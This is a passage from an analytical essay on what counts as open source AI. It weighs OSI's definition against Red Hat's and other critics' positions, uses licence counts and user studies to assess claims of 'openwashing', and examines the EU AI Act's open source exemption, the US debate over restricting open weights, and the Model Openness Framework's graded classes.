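Vidal's other argument is stronger. He told Intel that some components "really shouldn't be open", for reasons of copyright and privacy. OSI gives the example of patients who let researchers use their records to develop AI but not publish them. In All Things Open's *For the good of us all*, Maffulli explains that EU law lets developers train on copyrighted works under its exceptions for text and data mining, but not redistribute them. A rule that required developers to release every dataset would therefore exclude models they had trained legally.

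Maffulli compares data information to an exception in the GPL, the best-known free software licence, which lets programmers leave out the source code of standard operating system components. The comparison is weak because the GPL makes that exception for components users normally have already, whereas nobody outside a hospital has its patients' records.

Privacy and copyright are good reasons not to publish training data, but they don't determine what the model should be called. Schneier accepts the privacy argument for medical records and suggests calling such models "open weights". That would be unfair to a hospital that released its code and a detailed description of its data, because DeepSeek gets the same name for releasing neither. OSI objects that a stricter rule would limit open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. OLMo shows that a lab can build a general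 language model within that niche, but that doesn't help a team that wants to build a model for reading cancer scans.

### The case for weights without data

Other critics think OSI demands too much. Red Hat, which sells open source software to businesses, sets its minimum at weights under an open source licence plus open source software components. Chris Wright, its chief technology officer, argues that most people who improve models adjust the weights, by fine-tuning or other means, without touching the original data. He also argues that any single item in that data has only a weak connection to how the model behaves. A participant in the forum thread *Training data access* adds that people need the data only to reproduce the weights, and that neither the four freedoms nor the OSD grants a right to replicate a build.

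Wright is probably correct about what most developers do, though Red Hat has a commercial interest, since it sells products that include IBM's openly licensed Granite models. But most developers fine-tune partly because they have no choice. A company with the original data can choose the method that suits the change, fine-tuning to alter a model's tone or retraining to remove something it should never have learned. OSI aims to give outsiders the same ability to modify a system as its original developers, and weights alone don't do that. The forum participant's point about builds is fair against anyone who demands an exact copy, but it doesn't address the needs of an auditor, who wants to find the source of a bias and doesn't need to rebuild the model.

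DeepSeek R1 and Muse Glimmer would probably meet Red Hat's minimum, at least for their weights. Llama would not, because Meta's licence isn't open source. Schneier, who wants a much stricter definition than OSI's, also calls Llama open source "in name only".

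## Openwashing in marketing and regulation

Vidal told Intel that there is "a lot of open washing" in AI, but he gave no figures.

### What a company gains from the label

Suppose a company puts a model's weights online under a licence that shuts out its largest rivals, and calls the model open source. Journalists repeat the phrase, and developers who know it from software expect the rights that usually come with it. Some of them build tools for the model, publish fine-tuned versions and report faults, at no cost to the company. Other developers then choose the model because the tools already exist. When legislators write rules for AI, the company can claim any relief they give to open source.

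Free weights would attract many of these developers whatever they were called. The label matters only when people rely on it instead of reading the licence, as a busy manager or a legislator might. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), including OSI's Katie Steen-James, describe openwashing as selective disclosure that improves a company's reputation without making it more accountable.

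The gain is mostly indirect. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue.

Vidal also told Intel that legislation around the world makes exceptions for open source AI "even though there's no clear definition of that as of yet", and he presented the OSAID as a first definition. OSI had published it that day, so he had a reason to stress the lack of one.

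### What the licence counts show

In October 2025 Gabriel Toscano of Duke University presented a study of model licences on Hugging Face in a conference track hosted by the Open Source Initiative. He downloaded the records of 20,069 models with "open" in their name or metadata. Of these, 58% had no known licence, 23% were under Apache 2.0 and 5% under MIT. The four most common Llama licences together covered about 3%.

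Toscano also counted 2,028 models published by prominent AI labs:

| Lab | Models | Under Apache 2.0 or MIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 39 | 85% |
| Microsoft | 427 | 74% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 362 | 65% |
| Google | 1,050 | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 78 | 26% |
| Meta | 70 | 0% |

Meta was the only one of these six labs with no model under either licence, though it has since released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Other labs have similar restrictions. One of Alibaba's licences has a threshold of 100 million monthly users, and xAI bars people from training other models on Grok 2's output. Toscano found that labs generally put restrictive licences on their largest models and standard ones on smaller or older models.

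He concluded that custom licences were becoming more common, and saw this as a sign of growing openwashing. His monthly counts don't support that general trend. In the keyword sample, new models under Llama licences peaked at 74 in November 2024 and fell to 8 in September 2025, while Apache 2.0 reached its highest count, 528, in July 2025. Toscano has since become OSI's Open Source AI Fellow, and he gave a new talk on the state of open source AI at All Things Open in 2026. OSI announced the talk on 1 December in *ATO 2026* (2026).

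The analyst firm RedMonk did a much larger count of about 2.9 million models in May 2026. Its *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that almost 70% had no licence and more than two thirds of the rest had an OSI-approved one. Toscano's keyword sample gives nearly the same result, with Apache 2.0 and MIT making up about 69% of the licensed models. So most people who choose a licence choose a genuine open source one.

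But these counts give a student's experiment the same weight as Llama. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to the Open Source Initiative (OSI). Only five of the ten most used models in a Mozilla report had an OSI-approved licence. Ten models is a small sample, but the result fits Toscano's finding about large models.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also checked what developers release along with the weights. Its report *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" that OSI asks for. Mozilla lists the ten criteria of the OSD beside this result, although the data requirement comes from the OSAID. The sample was not random. In the report's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss model that was not among the sixteen, whose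 makers released the weights, data and training code. The check is good evidence that leading open-weight models don't meet the OSAID, but not that their developers claimed they did, and Mozilla itself uses "open" to mean downloadable weights.

### What the counts say about intent

To show openwashing, a researcher needs to find both a claim of openness and a product that falls short of it. Licence tags record only the terms of use. Toscano's keyword search would pick up a model whose description merely mentions OpenAI, and miss a restricted model that its developer calls open source only in a keynote speech.

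A missing tag is even weaker evidence, because whoever uploaded the model may have forgotten to add a licence. It still leaves users without clear permission to do anything with the model. Wrong tags can mislead people even when nobody intends to. RedMonk notes that some developers trained models using Llama and then labelled them Apache 2.0, which Meta's terms don't allow. A company that trusted the tag could breach Meta's licence without knowing it.

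A company's conduct after a complaint is more informative. Meta had known of OSI's objection since 2023, and OSI was still making it in 2025. But Meta openly disputed OSI's definition, so it may have believed its own description.

It also matters who makes the claim. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, uses Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an example of openwashing, but does not quote Moonshot calling it open source. The term was plainly wrong when he wrote in July, because Moonshot had promised the weights but not yet released them. However, the example may show only that other people used the term carelessly.

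### Users who judge openness by usefulness

The main evidence against a strict view of the label comes from people who run these models at home. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's model. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to sort them by topic. One researcher then read and coded a sample of the most discussed threads. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another.

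Some members, whom Lee and colleagues call purists, wanted to protect the term "open source", but they disagreed about what it required. One group wanted the weights, code and data, so that anyone could rebuild the model. Another argued that the code for running a model was enough, since software licences had never required a program's icons and other assets to be open.

The pragmatists cared about what a release let them do. One called a language model's source "economically useless" because few people could afford to retrain the model. Others pointed out that the commercial limits in restrictive licences were far above what an individual or a typical business would earn from a model. Members knew that Meta had commercial motives and had gained an early lead from the projects built on Llama, but they didn't mind as long as they benefited too.

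Lee and colleagues accept that misuse of "open source" is worth guarding against, but argue that critics who look only at formal definitions miss why partly open models are valuable. Their study is strong evidence against the idea that developers adopted Llama mainly because the label fooled them. But people who debate licences in their spare time are among the least likely to be fooled, so the study tells us little about a hospital manager buying software, or a legislator. It also ends before Meta released Llama 4, whose licence gives a hobbyist in Europe no rights.

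The pragmatists are right that most of them lose nothing under Meta's terms, and that is a good reason to use Llama. It doesn't settle whether Meta should call Llama open source, because a company that relies on that label may be one the licence excludes.

### Whether the EU exemption is a loophole

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) warned in *Rethinking open source generative AI* that the EU's AI Act would treat open source systems differently, so it was urgent to work out which ones were really open. The obvious fear was that a company could avoid duties by calling a restricted model open source.

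The exemption is for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Its benefits are modest, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear:

| Duty | Open source, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
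| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Assess risks, test the model, report incidents and secure it | Does not apply | Applies |

The Commission presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) to train a model. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. An open source licence doesn't affect either decision.

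In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which licences qualify. A qualifying licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must not charge for any of this. The Commission names several terms that disqualify a licence, including a ban on commercial use and a requirement, much like Meta's, for extra licensing above a certain number of monthly users.

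The Commission's position on use limits is less clear. In one paragraph it says a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from rules on attribution and on redistributing the model under similar terms. Four paragraphs later it permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate unfairly. The Commission is more lenient on this point than OSI, which makes no such exception.

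The threshold of 700 million users is enough to disqualify the licence of Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025. The exclusion of people and companies in the EU very likely disqualifies it too, since the Commission wants the model available to "anyone interested". Meta could defend parts of its use policy on safety grounds, but a ban that covers even a certified electric company looks hard to justify as proportionate. The required "Built with Llama" notice probably counts as attribution, which the Commission allows.

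Scout therefore does not qualify for the exemption, whether or not it poses a systemic risk. If Meta has placed it on the EU market, which can happen through an application that contains the model, Meta must meet at least the five duties that apply to every non-exempt provider. Because the model came out before August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The feared loophole does not exist for Llama under the Commission's reading, but that reading isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Meta could argue that the Act requires only a licence that "allows for the access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model", and that Llama's licence does this for nearly everyone. Relying on this argument would be risky, because the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum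 fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Vidal's complaint about the missing definition was fair in October 2024. The Act already mentioned access, usage, modification and distribution, but it did not specify whether a user threshold was acceptable. The guidelines settled that nine months later.

The EU's legislators deliberately let a provider qualify for the exemption by publishing the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, without the training code or data information that OSI's definition requires. They considered such a release transparent enough. Muse Glimmer could therefore be exempt if Meta publishes that information and the model poses no systemic risk, even though it isn't open source AI by OSI's definition. Meta would not be exploiting a misleading label by using the exemption, and it would still have to publish a summary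 of the training content.

### The US debate over restricting open weights

In the summer of 2026 OSI faced a different threat. In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, published in the August members' newsletter, its executive director, O'Brien (2026), wrote that the US government was considering trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open weights and open source AI. Chinese models were probably a large part of the reason. Mozilla reports that in August eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight.

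O'Brien argued that restrictions would make Americans less able to study and secure these models while the rest of the world kept using them, and that start-ups would suffer before the big labs did. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

People can defend open weights and still refuse to call them open source. Someone can believe that DeepSeek R1 should be legal to download, for example, but object if DeepSeek calls it open source AI. OSI made this distinction that August in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, writing that open weights have "immediate value" but that weights alone don't give people the access they need to use, study, share and modify a system.

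O'Brien's newsletter is less consistent with OSI's strictness. He argues that small teams depend on being able to "see, modify, and run" what they use. Open weights let teams run a model and modify it to some extent, but OSI usually complains that teams can't see how the developer made it. O'Brien uses the same argument to defend open weights and open source AI, so he credits open weights with a benefit that OSI elsewhere reserves for open source AI.

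OSI's definition of "open weights" requires an approved licence, so it excludes several of Moonshot's Kimi models, whose "Modified MIT" licence is not open source, according to RedMonk. A block-list aimed at Chinese models could easily include Kimi. If O'Brien meant to defend those models too, he was using "open weights" in the ordinary sense that OSI rejects.

OSI may at least be winning the argument over what to call these models. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) notes that the language has shifted from "open source" to "open weight" models, as Meta's own wording has.

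### Grading openness instead of defining it

Another way to deal with openwashing is to grade models. Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, presented the Model Openness Tool as a way to fight it. Le Hors works at IBM and co-chairs the Linux Foundation group behind the tool, which applies a scheme called the Model Openness Framework. The framework lists 17 components and sorts models into three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture, final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, and summary documents about the model and its data.
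- Class II, "Open Tooling Model": all of that, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science Model": all of that, plus the training datasets, the code for preparing them, a research paper and weights saved partway through training.

The grades measure how much a developer has released, with no partial credit for a restrictive licence. Every component needs a licence that allows unrestricted use, so the terms on Llama's weights would keep the model from reaching even Class III. The grades therefore don't support Meta's argument for a spectrum of openness as it applies to licences.

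DeepSeek R1 does much better. According to Smith and colleagues, it was in Class III in January 2025, so DeepSeek could accurately advertise an "Open Model" while withholding its training code and data. A hospital that released everything except its patients' scans could reach Class II at best, since Class I requires the datasets. Unlike a plain "open weights" label, the grades would show that the hospital had released more than DeepSeek. But they would not show that the hospital's model met the OSAID and R1 did not.

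Vidal told Intel that OSI based its own checklist of components on this framework. OSI then set a single pass mark, and according to a student's account, Vidal rejects degrees of openness altogether. OSI's closest thing to a reply is a statement in its FAQ that a baseline doesn't stop others from "formulating and demanding more requirements". That leaves room for Class I, which requires more than the OSAID, but doesn't address Class III, which labels models below OSI's baseline "open". And because OSI doesn't certify individual systems, it has no rating of its own for a buyer comparing two models.

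A participant in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* objected that a gradient would make openwashing easier, because several meanings of "open source AI" would give companies more room for deceptive claims. This is a fair worry about a class called "Open Model", but grading can also expose such claims. The European Open Source AI Index, which Blankvoort and Dingemanse help to run, scores models on many dimensions. In August 2025 it ranked Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, as the least open "open" AI assistant, a comparison that a pass-or-fail test could not have made.

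Grades are harder to use than a single label. In slides for SciLifeLab (2025), a Swedish research centre, a co-author of the Model Openness Framework acknowledged that the framework is complicated for developers to implement and that most users don't understand what the licences mean. A buyer who won't read Meta's licence is unlikely to study a list of 17 components, so OSI's yes or no is more useful to them. An auditor choosing between two open-weight models would learn more from the grades.
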